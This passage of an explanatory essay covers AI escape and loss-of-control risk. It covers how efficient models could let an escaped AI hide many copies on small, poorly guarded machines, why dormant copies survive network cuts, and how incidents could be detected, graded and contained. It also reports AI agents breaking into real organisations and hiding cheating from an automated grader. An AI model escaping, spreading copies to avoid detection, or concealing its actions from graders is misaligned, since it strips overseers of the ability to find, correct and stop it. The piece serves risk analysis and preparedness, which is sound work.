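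A pool of 1,600 accelerators could run 100 copies of the original model but 800 of the new one. The number of hiding places might grow even more, because small computers are much more common than large ones. If 100 poorly guarded sites had at least 16 spare accelerators and 3,000 had at least two, the new model could run in 30 times as many places. Each copy would also use less electricity. At 700 watts per accelerator, two draw 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a hair dryer, while 16 draw about 11.

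The extra copies would make the escape much harder to reverse. Suppose investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each copy. They would then have about a 60% chance of finding all of ten copies, but less than a 2% chance of finding all of 80. If one copy survives and can spread again, they have to search again.

An escaped AI probably couldn't make this change quickly by itself, because it would have to train a successor with new weights. The more worrying possibility is that the developer trains the efficient version before the escape, since developers have strong commercial reasons to do so. Some of the saving doesn't need a new architecture. For instance, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

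A design that only reduces the number of calculations would do less to help an AI hide. A model with a trillion weights would run faster but still need enough memory to hold them all. Developers could therefore track this risk by recording the smallest set of machines on which each model runs usefully, as well as how well it performs.

### Does it matter who runs the chip factories?

As long as people run the chip factories, they can in principle stop an escaped AI from replacing its hardware, but this would work slowly. If a tenth of the AI's working accelerators broke each year, about 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after twenty. An eightfold gain in efficiency would offset almost twenty years of these losses. People would also have to keep new chips away from the AI throughout, and it might still buy them through companies that looked legitimate or break into machines that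 other people had bought.

An AI that controlled its own chip production could replace lost hardware and expand, so waiting would no longer help people. It would also need power, materials, spare parts and robots that could maintain all the equipment. No current AI has anything close to this, and factories would be hard to hide. But if people had let AI run the factories with little supervision, they might not be able to retake control of the factories without losing their own chip supply.

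### Extremely costly or impossible to reverse

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy deals with the most serious cases, in which regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for responding to the costly cases, but they have to prepare beforehand to keep an incident from becoming irreversible, because no response would work after that.

The taxonomy divides the extremely costly cases into accidental ones and adversarial ones, in which an AI is intentionally undermining human control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Automatic circuit breakers suit these cases because breaking the connection between the systems may be enough. An adversarial AI would adapt to what people did, so people would have to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until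 they had checked that it had worked.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* matches the responses to three classes of severity:

| Class | Adversarial AI | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, required human approval |
| 1 | Cut networks and deny it compute, with international help | Regulators order shutdowns and divide up national networks |
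| 2 | Shut down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Several countries shut systems down together |

Each response should do damage roughly proportionate to the damage it prevents. People can restart one data centre after shutting it down, but a long power cut would interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water for many more people than the AI had harmed so far. Leaders might therefore hesitate until the AI had spread too far for a smaller response to work.

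People have the best chance of reversing an escape during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable AI has got out but still depends on machines that people can identify. Efficient architectures would shorten that window, because the AI could set up spare copies on small machines sooner. Weaker agents could also be hard to remove if they were spread across cloud servers and home devices.

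Stopping an AI also doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If people cut a network and later reconnect it, dormant copies might start running again. People could leave the network off, replace the affected machines or search for every remaining copy, but each option becomes more expensive as the number of places where copies could be stored grows.

### Would anyone recognise the warning signs?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale based on methods that intelligence agencies use. The institute, a think tank, lists seven signs to watch for, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The sign most relevant to AI that designs architectures is drift, a gradual loss of alignment that could become worse if systems changed their own architecture or training. The scale has five warning levels above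 normal operation:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is large-scale |

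The 2026 break-ins are hard to place on this scale. Most happened during tests, which suggests Level 1, but a test connected to the internet is not controlled in the way Level 1 requires. The break-ins also affected real organisations, and OpenAI's agents sometimes hid cheating from an automated grader. Harm and concealment are both signs of Level 4.

The scale also works best if control weakens gradually, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks most likely. A sudden escape by a much more capable successor could skip the middle levels. The institute says that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but it doesn't present that number as a forecast.

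### RAND's work on emergencies

In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection depended mainly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools might not be enough, and containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

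They recommend that developers write clear rules for escalating incidents and practise using them. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and help track compute. These measures are modest, but they address mistakes that made the 2026 incidents worse. Clear escalation rules might have led OpenAI to stop its test after the June alarm, and with mandatory reporting, the Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner.

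If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three in 2025: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised AI to fight the escaped one. According to the description of this work in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. The specialised AI could hunt for copies of the escaped AI or compete with it for computing resources, but Vermeer was unsure that competing would work. An AI that hunted for copies might need almost as much freedom as the escaped one, which would create a second containment problem.

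Gruetzemacher therefore puts more emphasis on preparation. Power stations could keep physical off-switches that no software can override, and robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Governments could also stockpile food and medicine so that an emergency shutdown would do less harm. The robot safeguard would need hardware that enforces it and cryptography that an AI can't break. It would offer little protection if the escaped AI had designed the robots' chips. A manual power switch would still work if people could reach it and were willing to accept the blackout.
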